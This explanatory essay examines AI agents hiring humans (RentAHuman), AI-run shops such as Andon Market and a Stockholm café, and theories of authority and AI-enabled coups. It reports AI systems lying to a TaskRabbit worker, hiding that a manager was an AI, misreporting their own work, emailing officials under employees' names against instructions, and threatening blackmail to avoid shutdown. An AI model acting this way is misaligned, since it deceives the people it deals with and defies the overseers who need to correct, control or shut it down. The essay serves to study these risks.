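| The worker could keep a parcel worth $300 | No chance is high enough |

An employer who sometimes fails to pay has to catch more shirkers, because honest work is less attractive. And no amount of checking protects a $300 parcel from a worker who has only $40 to lose. Most couriers still don't steal, because they have consciences and jobs to keep, and they expect the owner to call the police. An AI agent working for a known company can rely on all of this, but an agent without a principal would have trouble establishing to the police who owned the parcel.

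### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known early example of an AI system using a human intermediary is from March 2023, when OpenAI published safety tests of its model GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

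After reading the log, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the testers had suggested using TaskRabbit, operated the account and relayed the messages. OpenAI also reported that the model was ineffective at the larger task. The episode showed that a model could write a convincing lie to a worker, but not that it could find, hire and supervise one by itself. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the episode is a poor guide to what they can do now. The worker's question is still relevant, because people who do odd jobs for strangers sometimes ask who they are working for.

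### RentAHuman

In February 2026, the programmers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a marketplace for this kind of work. An AI agent can search profiles, post a task and pay for it through software. The platform holds the fee until the employer accepts proof of the work, such as a photograph.

Workers were plentiful from the start. In its first week the site claimed 70,000 workers and had about 70 connected AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs*. Only 13% of the workers had linked a wallet to receive payment, so many had probably joined out of curiosity. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that by March more than 590,000 people were competing for 11,300 advertised tasks. In December RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000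 profiles but did not give the number of completed tasks.

Completed work is much harder to find. One early task offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a San Francisco post office. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that thirty people applied, but nobody had completed the task after two days. He does not explain why. Since there were plenty of applicants, the problem was probably in choosing one and giving them what they needed, which may have included proof that they were entitled to the parcel.

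Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on February 20. Employers had marked 37 of them completed and cancelled 50. Many listings were for several workers, bringing the total to 12,049 places. Workers had sent 50,953 applications and filled about 295 places, or 2.4%. Of the 37 listings marked completed, 35 showed no place filled. One of the researchers did a small task and submitted proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid.

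In March, Tani reported more than 5,500 completed jobs. That is hard to reconcile with the February listings, though agents can also hire people by direct message, and those jobs would not appear in public.

A later count does not suggest that the market matured quickly. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings found on May 31. RentAHuman had 980 of them, and two rival sites had one between them. Employers had already cancelled 531 of the listings. There were also 202 listings, some of them cancelled, that were promotions, offers of services or posts that asked nobody to do anything, rather than tasks.

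### Who was doing the hiring

Most of the employers on RentAHuman seem to have been human. Of the 779 real tasks in YeckehZaare's sample, 676 (87%) were labelled "human" and 72 (9%) were labelled with the name of an AI agent or bot, with only 20 different names among them. The labels are weak evidence, because 99 of the 303 listings in February had arrived through software connections and none of these had an AI label. A worker therefore could not tell from the label who or what was hiring. But Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

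Many of these humans wanted publicity. Gizmodo found that Liteplo worked for the company he had cited in launch week as a real business using the site. In October, Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try out the platform, paid someone in Budapest $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Pérez Colomé reports that marketing campaigns were among the most frequent assignments, though nobody has counted how many listings were advertisements.

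Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, spent two days as a worker and earned nothing. No agent contacted him, even after he cut his rate from $20 an hour to $5. He then applied for tasks himself, and every one was advertising for AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. For one job, putting up flyers at 50 cents each, he took a taxi to the meeting point, learned on the way that it had moved, and arrived to find that the flyers were not ready.

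Another task offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic. Rogers got the job almost at once, then realised it was a marketing stunt and stopped answering. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that the AI agent sent him ten messages in a day, at times every half hour, and then wrote to his work email. An AI employer can pester a worker like this because sending each message takes almost no effort. The messages did not speed up the delivery, because Rogers objected to the job itself.

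This record counts against the idea that an AI agent can already hire people for physical work on demand through an open marketplace. It matters less to an agent backed by a company. The bakery's purchasing agent could send a courier firm to the post office, and the firm would choose the driver, track the van and pay for a lost parcel. Buying a finished service leaves most of the principal-agent problem to a business that has already solved it. AI-run shops have also hired staff directly, with a company as the employer.

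### Working for an AI manager

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people work as hard for an AI manager as for a human one. The results vary with what the AI system does, but they don't support the claim that people generally refuse orders from software. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks. The experiment found no significant difference between AI and human managers in workers' performance, motivation or willingness to work for the manager again. When the same researchers asked people about replacing human managers with AI, most disapproved strongly.

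People may even accept lower pay from an AI manager. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 players of the video game Minecraft try to make a pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player and paid them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Effect on motivation, compared with a human manager |
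|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human who saw an AI system's recommendation | 26 cents | No clear change |
| AI system applying fixed rules | 18 cents | No clear change |
| Harsher AI system trained on other people's ratings | 11 cents | Lower |

Dong and colleagues suggest that a low rating from software feels less like an insult. But the players reported their own motivation, could not talk to one another and played for only about 40 minutes, so the effect might not last in a real job. Low pay also gives workers less to lose. If the parcel fee fell from $40 to $24, the employer would have to catch 83% of shirkers instead of 50%.

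People can work differently when they know that software will judge the result. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told about half that a person would grade the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, against 229) in less time. But for a given length, their captions were worse, whether humans or an AI system graded them. People in this group were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers inferred mostly from whether they pasted in text.

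These losses were modest, and the saving was large. Grading all the captions with AI cost $11.67, or about 6 cents per worker, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students cost $6,480, or about $31 per worker. At 6 cents per worker, an employer can afford to check everything, which raises *p* for any work that arrives as text or pictures.

Workers' honesty depends partly on whether they understand how they are checked. Earlier experiments by Alain Cohn and colleagues found that people lied more to machines than to humans when nobody could catch them. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added a risk of being caught and fined. Participants privately saw a random number and reported it, earning more money for higher numbers. They cheated about equally under human and machine checkers when they knew how the checking worked, but by larger amounts under a machine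 when they didn't. In that case, fewer people exaggerated a little under the machine, and more either told the truth or claimed the maximum.

An AI manager should therefore explain its checks, at least if it needs honest reports. Explaining them is easy for an open employer but harder for one that is hiding something, such as that it is software.

These experiments provide little evidence about hidden knowledge, because the tasks were simple and the instructions complete. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) provides some evidence from real workplaces, where workers whose tasks came from AI systems had fewer opportunities to ask questions or negotiate exceptions. One said they missed the connections they used to have with managers and other workers. Without such exchanges, an employer can fail to learn practical details, such as that the post office returns parcels on Fridays. A system that invited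 questions might do better, and could answer them at any hour.

### When the work has to stay secret

Directing people at a distance is hardest when the police would stop the work if they knew about it. An AI system acting without a principal might not be planning a crime, but like people who are, it could not let the workers or the authorities learn too much.

Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, studied this problem in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Leaders of terrorist groups have to delegate to people who may steal money, attack the wrong targets or use more violence than the leaders think wise. They can reduce these risks by requiring more reports and accounts and giving more instructions, but every record and contact gives the police something to find. A group therefore usually has to give up some secrecy to get tighter control.

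Al-Qaeda chose to keep a surprising amount of paperwork. In one memo that Shapiro discusses, a senior leader scolded a subordinate for keeping leftover travel allowance and not submitting the receipt to the accountant. Members shared a cause and risked death for it, but they still needed someone to check their expenses.

Groups that want precise results need more control, which exposes them more, while groups that want only disruption can let their followers improvise. This difference helps explain Russia's recent sabotage campaign in Europe, which relies partly on strangers whom its handlers find online. Daniela Richterova and colleagues compared this arrangement to the gig economy in a 2024 article in the *RUSI Journal*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though online recruits did not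 carry out all of them.

The recruits have often been unreliable and easy to catch. In March 2024 a group led by Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old British man, set fire to a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. The fire did about £1 million of damage, but Earl's contact complained that he had gone ahead without approval and that better coordination would have achieved more. Police arrested Earl within weeks, and in 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. A Polish court convicted 14 members of another network in December 2023. They had prepared to derail trains carrying aid to Ukraine, but police arrested them before they could do it.

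A 2025 study by two research institutes, GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identified 131 people linked to 110 incidents and found that at least 35 had criminal records. Ukraine's security service said the same year that it had identified more than 800 Ukrainians recruited by Russia over two years, including 240 minors. These figures leave out anyone the authorities never identified, so they don't show what share of recruits get caught, but they suggest that the handlers had few good recruits to choose from.

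Russia can tolerate such losses because the handlers stay out of reach and almost any damage serves their purpose. If an attempt fails, they can try again with someone else. Most things that an AI system might want to build are less tolerant of failure. A data centre is useless if one essential part is missing, and a worker who wires one part wrongly may ruin the others. The European cases are therefore worrying evidence that a hidden employer can cause harm, but weak evidence that one could run a long and exacting project. North Korea's IT workers are stronger evidence of that, though they had a state's support and did most of the skilled work themselves.

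### What an AI employer changes

A human handler can pay close attention to only a few people. An AI system could read every report as it arrived, answer each worker in their own language and remember every earlier conversation. It could do this for ten thousand workers at once. When the work is legal and the results are visible, this should make remote direction much better than it has been.

An AI system could also hire several people for the same small job. If three workers independently photograph the same shop and each has a 70% chance of doing it honestly, the chance of getting at least one genuine photograph is about 97%. Discrepancies between the photographs would also help to expose the cheats.

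When the work is secret, this advantage becomes a disadvantage, because every extra worker, like every helper of a front company, might inform the police. If each worker independently had a 2% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be 18% with ten workers and 87% with a hundred. Shapiro's trade-off also remains even if an AI system can easily give each worker more attention, because every message it sends leaves a record on somebody's phone.

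An AI employer is also limited to the evidence it receives from the worker, and a photograph can be old or show the wrong door. Asking for more proof helps but makes the job less attractive. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of tasks required a photograph and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. If supplying such proof added $5 worth of trouble to the parcel job, the required chance of detection would rise from 50% to 62.5%.

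Some workers will want to know who is paying, and better supervision may not reassure them. Rogers gave up $110 because he disliked the answer. Others won't ask, particularly if the job is small, legal and paid on time. Whether people would do a $40 errand for an AI system is a separate question from whether they would obey it because they thought it had a right to command them.

### Who the employer is

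A worker who isn't paid for a job done for an AI agent needs someone to sue. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer in Iran, lists the agent's developer, the company that holds the account, and the platform as possible parties to the contract.

In the United States, the contract would usually bind whoever put the agent to use, as with the bakery's flour orders. More often, the worker's problem is finding out who that is, since a listing may show only a made-up name. A platform that knew the account holder's identity could disclose it when a dispute arose.

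Courts have disagreed for years about whether people who work through apps are employees, who typically have rights such as a minimum wage, or independent contractors, who typically do not. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their work. In January 2026 an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. JURIST's commentary argues that detailed instructions from an AI agent would strengthen a worker's claim to be an employee. If so, the close supervision that makes AI employers effective could also make their principals responsible for wages, taxes and injuries.

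Criminal law has a different gap, because most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness. If an AI agent with a broad goal gives a worker an unlawful task that the agent's owner never foresaw and the worker did not understand, a prosecutor might be unable to prove the required state of mind against anyone. A victim could still sue the owner for negligence if the harm was foreseeable.

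If an AI agent had no principal, a contract might bind nobody on the employer's side. A prudent worker would then ask for the money in advance. But a worker who already has the $40 no longer risks losing it by staying home, so *L* falls to zero and the incentive to make the trip disappears.

A platform that holds the fee can solve the problem of trust for both sides, because the worker trusts the platform instead of the employer. The platform can then decide who may hire and who may work. The JURIST commentary describes its writer's attempt to register with RentAHuman from Iran. The site replied that its tasks were not available in that country.

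## What happened when AI agents ran businesses

A shop needs premises, permits, suppliers, staff and customers. Since 2025 a few companies have put AI agents in charge of small shops and published what happened. Most of these trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup with about ten employees. Its main customers are AI companies that want to know how well their models work without supervision, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*.

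### Vending machines in offices

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom in 2025 and called the experiment Project Vend. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

The shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800 in about a month. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" if it were expanding into vending.

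Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic had also given the agent customer-tracking software and changed the setup in other ways, so the newer models were not the only cause of the improvement. The Decoder points out that the agent still made legal mistakes. It favored fixing the price of a large onion delivery months in advance until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

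Hostile customers were a harder test. In late 2025, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the AI agent running a similar vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, as Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts.

Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, believed a human could not do much better than the current office vending agent. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for such a simple business. The business had free premises, customers who worked nearby, and an owner who already had a bank account.

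### Andon Market

Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund next tried a shop on an ordinary street. They signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of the premises, with $100,000, a company card and internet access. Its task was to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

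Luna chose the name, decor, opening hours and stock, which includes books, candles, prints and games. It found painters online and commissioned a mural. Claw Times, citing Andon Labs' account, reports that within five minutes of starting work Luna had advertised for staff on several job sites and uploaded the business's articles of incorporation. Luna could write the advertisements itself, but the articles, which showed that a real company was hiring, came from its owners. It then interviewed applicants and hired two people without, according to Claw Times, telling them that it was an AI system.

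SFist (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule any staff for the shop's opening day, April 10, 2026. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. A visitor that month found many candles and no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

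Sales had reached only about $2,000 by late April. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The store was still losing money in September, when a reporter for SFGate found that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that sales did not cover even the cost of running the AI model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes his account.

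That is a loss of about $8,000 a month over five months. At that rate the money would run out around the end of April 2027, with well over a year left on the lease. The losses may shrink, because the early months included the cost of fitting out the shop. If the money does run out, the landlord can still seek the rent from Andon Labs.

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* described the founders as free to sit back and observe, while SFGate reported that humans still had to approve any decision. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, Luna has access to the bank account and the tools for buying and hiring but refers some matters to a human "Board".

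The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, fits this middle version. One worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which humans at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

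Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at the shop and guarantees their pay. It says no one's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone. Petersson has also described his firm's businesses as having no human decision-makers. That description is more accurate for how Luna buys candles than for how it lost an employee.

The remaining staff use their own judgement a good deal. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and "there's an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the shop floor empty. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still considers Luna a decent manager, particularly when someone needs time off.

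### A café in Stockholm

On April 18, 2026, Andon Labs opened a second business, a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini. By June Andon Labs had switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), though a barista said some things still went wrong.

The humans again found the premises and took the lease. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, they handed the café to Mona with some starting capital, and it applied for permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two people after phone interviews. Mona also signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Nobody has said how long the experiment will last, so Mona may have committed its sponsor to paying for electricity after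 the café closes.

The permits are the most informative part of this trial because they required dealing with officials who had no stake in its success. Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, the digital identification that Swedes use for most official business. BankID belongs to an individual with a Swedish personal number, so a human would have had to log in if the website had required it. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), citing Andon Labs' own description, reports that the police returned Mona's first sketch of the seating.

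Mona's dealings with the city's alcohol licensing office went worse. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it sent emails there under the names of two employees, and did so again after Andon Labs had told it to stop. The employees had not agreed to let it use their names. To prevent this, a company would need something firmer than an instruction, such as a rule that a human sends all letters to officials.

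Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. By a later count, sales had passed $5,700 and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, according to Daily Sabah. Much of the spending went on one-time setup costs, so these early figures are weak evidence of whether the café could cover its costs.

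### Who held the standing

The table covers Andon Market and the Stockholm café. Neither trial has published a full timetable, so some of the waits are unknown.

| Requirement | Who held the standing | How long it took | Could the AI agent have obtained it without its backers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Andon Labs, and in Stockholm a company called Vectorview AB | No wait for the agents | Probably not, because a human has to take part at some stage |
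| Lease | Andon Labs | No wait, since humans arranged it first | Not in its own name |
| Bank account and card | The company | No wait | No, because a bank has to identify a human |
| Permits | The company running the café | Unknown, but the police returned the first seating application | It could apply where nobody checked identity, but a legal person would have to hold the permit |
| Suppliers | The company, which has to pay for what the agent orders | Unknown | Probably for goods paid for in advance, but not for a three-year electricity contract |
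| Staff | Andon Labs, as the employer | Five minutes to advertise in San Francisco, and an unknown time to hire | For odd jobs paid in advance, but not for regular employment |

The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website lists Vectorview AB as its operator. Vectorview was Andon Labs' original name, so the agents started with a company that already existed. Even Manfred, the agent whose developer said it had formed its own company, probably needed a human for some of the paperwork, and Delaware's proposed AI-managed company would need a member.

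The last column is based on the law and on experience elsewhere, because neither agent tried to operate without its backers. It also assumes that an agent deals honestly. North Korea's IT workers got jobs and bank accounts through fronts, and an AI agent might do the same with human help.

The first three rows matter most. Once Andon Labs had supplied a company, an address and a way to pay, Luna and Mona could do most of the rest by email and telephone. But they relied on this one sponsor for all three. If Andon Labs cancelled the card and closed the shop, Luna would also lose its suppliers and staff, however well Luna had treated them.

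### Mistakes and missing authority

A rough way to tell a failure of competence from a failure of standing is to ask whether a good human manager with the same card and authority would also have failed. She would not have ordered the eggs or forgotten to staff the opening day, but she could not have bound the company to a lease unless its owners had authorised her to sign.

Better models have reduced failures of competence. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, though its agent gained no legal standing in that time. Luna's model dates from early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since, so its record at Andon Market is a poor guide to how well the best current models could run the same shop. Some of Luna's lapses might have been fixed without a better model. For example, a weekly reminder to read the attendance policy would probably have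 led Luna to address the lateness months earlier.

Agents' standing has not improved comparably. In 2025 a company had to supply the vending agent's premises, legal entity and bank account, and in 2026 a company supplied the same things to Luna and Mona. Companies have become willing to let agents do more with these resources, from pricing snacks to interviewing staff, and that willingness can grow quickly if the agents do well. Andon Labs could have let Luna dismiss the late worker without review, but the dismissal would have taken effect only because Andon Labs was the employer.

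Lack of standing caused no reported delay in either business because the humans had dealt with it before the agents started. An owner who wants an AI agent to run an ordinary shop can therefore expect more trouble from the agent's purchasing than from its legal status.

### Sponsors and curious customers

These businesses had advantages that an unknown shop would lack. A landlord who let premises to Andon Labs was dealing with a startup that had investors, not with Luna. Newspapers and television stations on several continents gave both businesses free advertising. Neither trial can show whether a landlord or a bank would accept an AI agent without such a company behind it.

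Many customers came because of the experiment. Qahwa World reported that the café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day. Its sales of 44,000 kronor in two weeks come to roughly 40 to 60 kronor per customer, about the price of a coffee. A student told Euronews (2026) that she wanted to see what having an AI manager was like. In San Francisco, the human in charge of the shop floor told Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), "We're not pushing sales." According to the post in Luna's name, novelty brings people in only once. When an *IEEE Spectrum* reporter visited in September, two customers had come in during the clerk's first hour, and both left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

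The losses are weak evidence too. Nobody gave a human the same $100,000 and freedom to open a shop on that street, and many new shops lose money in their first five months. The founders said from the beginning that they did not expect Andon Market to make much money. A fairer trial would have humans and AIs manage similar shops without telling customers which was which, though it would be hard to hide this from the staff.

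Goodwill from outsiders may also run out. Willison objects that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, such as the police officer who had to deal with Mona's sketch. One odd application is a small nuisance, but if ten thousand agents sent similar ones, the police would have a good reason to require BankID, which would close a route that is open to agents today.

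More varied evidence may come from other owners. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for errands, says on its Y Combinator page that it is using the service in an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, so that other people can hand theirs to AI agents with access to email, telephone and banking. These owners would supply the company and the bank account, as Andon Labs did, but their customers might come only for the service and not because an AI runs the business.

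## Legitimacy, payment and threats as ways to be obeyed

The AI manager at Andon Market sometimes asks a clerk to check something in the back room. He might go because he thinks a manager is entitled to ask, because he wants his wages, or because he is afraid of losing his job. He complies in all three cases, but only the first involves legitimacy, the belief among those who obey that whoever gives the orders has the right to give them. An AI system with no recognised position might still have money, or a file that someone wants to keep private, and could try to use payment or threats to get people to comply.

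### Weber's types of authority

The German sociologist Max Weber set out the standard classification of legitimate authority in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. The last column applies it to AI systems.

| Type | Why people obey | Example | Could an AI system have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Valid rules give the holder of this office the right to issue the order | A tax inspector | Yes, if an institution gives it the role |
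| Traditional | People have always obeyed whoever holds this position | A hereditary chief | Not soon, because it has no past |
| Charismatic | The leader seems to have extraordinary gifts | A prophet or war hero | Perhaps, with some followers |

Legal authority is the easiest kind for an AI system to use because it belongs to the office rather than its occupant. A driver photographed by a speed camera pays the fine because the authority that relies on the camera has the right to fine her, not because she respects the camera. Charisma also depends on other people, though it looks more like something a gifted speaker could generate alone. Weber thought it lasted only as long as followers recognised it, and he expected them to lose faith in a leader who brought them no success.

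Weber considered rule relatively unstable when it rested purely on material interest. The American psychologist Tom Tyler gives a practical reason. People who obey for pay or from fear have no reason to continue when nobody is checking, so their ruler has to watch them constantly. People who accept an authority as legitimate largely supervise themselves.

AI weakens this argument by making supervision cheap, at least for work that leaves a digital record. An employer that can check all of a worker's output for a few cents, as in Almog and colleagues' caption-writing experiment, loses less by lacking legitimacy. But the employer can check only what it thought to measure, and a worker who feels no obligation may not report other problems, such as a blocked fire exit.

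### Obeying the law in Chicago

Tyler tested these ideas in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. The interviewers asked people how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked how likely people thought they were to get caught, whether they considered each act wrong, and how far they felt they ought to obey the police and the courts.

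Believing that an illegal act was wrong was the best predictor of obedience. Legitimacy also predicted obedience after Tyler controlled for moral beliefs, expected punishment and friends' opinions, while the expected risk of punishment added little. Among people who had dealt with the police or courts, fair treatment improved their view of the authorities more than a favourable result did.

The study is weaker evidence that legitimacy causes obedience. People reported their own offences, and someone who rarely breaks the law may say they respect it because that fits how they already live. Reinterviewing the same people helps show which came first, but it cannot rule out something else influencing both respect for the law and obedience. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in 2017 and concluded that nobody had yet shown that fairer treatment makes people more law-abiding.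 Police in Queensland and Scotland have tried a fairer way of talking to drivers at roadside stops. Drivers in Queensland thought better of the police afterwards, while those in Scotland were slightly less satisfied.

### A fine that made parents later

Money can also displace a sense of obligation. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels, a little under $3, whenever a parent came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks, but it did not rise at the other four. After the six centres dropped the fine, their parents kept coming late.

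One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known what a centre might do if they were persistently late, and inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Either way, the result depends on the fine being small, since a charge of 500 shekels would surely have brought most parents in on time.

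The experiment is a warning mainly for organisations that already have goodwill to lose, since an AI agent hiring strangers for errands has little. If a hospital let an AI manager pay nurses a small bonus for each extra task, the nurses might stop doing any extra work that was unpaid.

### Threats from strangers

Threats require no standing, but the victim must believe that the threat is real and that giving in will end it. The second is hard for an anonymous program to establish, since it could keep a copy of a stolen file and make another demand later.

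Ransomware gives a rough idea of how often such threats work. Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with attackers, reported that victims paid in about 85% of its cases in early 2019 but only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups account for much of the fall, and victims have also learned that attackers break their promises. A 23% success rate can still support a criminal business that attacks thousands of companies, but it would be poor for somebody who needed a particular official to sign a particular document.

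AI models can make threats. In one scenario from tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, a fictional executive was about to shut down Claude Opus 4. The model threatened to expose the executive's affair in 96% of runs. No human had to decide whether to give in, so the tests don't show how well such a threat would work.

### Why officers join a coup

Someone who seizes a government by force has no right to give orders but still needs armed people to obey them. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227, about half, succeeded. They define a coup as an open and illegal attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Because everyone in their data already had a position inside the state, the success rate is very weak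 evidence about the chances of an outsider, human or AI.

Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in coups in Ghana, how a small group can take over a large army. Most officers want to be on the winning side and do not want to fight one another, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Plotters seize the radio station because a confident broadcast can persuade everyone that the coup has already won, which makes it much more likely to win.

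Suppose an officer expects to lose three times as much by joining a coup that fails as by resisting one that succeeds. Whatever his political opinions, he should join only if he thinks the coup has a better than 75% chance of success, where the two risks balance (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). A broadcast that raises thousands of officers' estimates from 70% to 80% can decide the outcome within an hour.

Legitimate authority can also defeat an armed threat. In February 1981, rebel Spanish officers held the parliament at gunpoint while tanks patrolled Valencia. That night King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution, and by the next day the coup had collapsed. The king was commander-in-chief, so his words counted as an order, and every officer who saw the broadcast knew that the others had seen it too. An AI system could fake such a speech,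 but officers could telephone the palace to check whether it was real.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need to win officers over. Davidson, who also sets out the case on the podcast AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), is a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

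1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and others who could refuse to cooperate.
2. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks could do much of these people's work.
3. Whoever controlled the AI systems could then seize or keep power without these people's consent.

Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk. They worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the most dangerous capabilities.

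David Hume wrote in 1741 that a tyrant might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Weber noted that a ruler with a loyal enough staff could do without legitimacy among everyone else. If AI systems could replace the guards and the staff, the ruler would no longer depend on their opinion either.

The argument is most convincing for work that consists of reading, planning and watching. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people. AI systems could read a population's messages with a tiny fraction of that staff. They would also avoid the problem Singh describes, because copies that all obey one commander don't have to guess which side the others will take.

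Physical control is further off, since armies still rely on human soldiers to hold a city. But AI might make a coup possible by replacing only some of the people involved. If the plotters once needed 1,000 willing officers and AI could do the work of 900, they would have to find only 100, whom they could choose for loyalty or pay very well.

People first have to put the AI systems in a position to act. Legislatures fund weapons, generals decide what to accept, and engineers install the software, so they could refuse before they lose the power to. But they may see no reason to refuse, because each purchase could make sense on its own as a way to save money or keep up with a rival army. They would also have no warning if the systems had a secret loyalty.

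The uniformity of AI systems could also protect against a coup. If developers trained military systems to refuse unlawful orders, and the training worked, every copy would refuse at once, which no human army has ever done. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this training, along with audits for hidden loyalties. Their argument is still a forecast, because nobody has yet attempted the sort of coup they describe.

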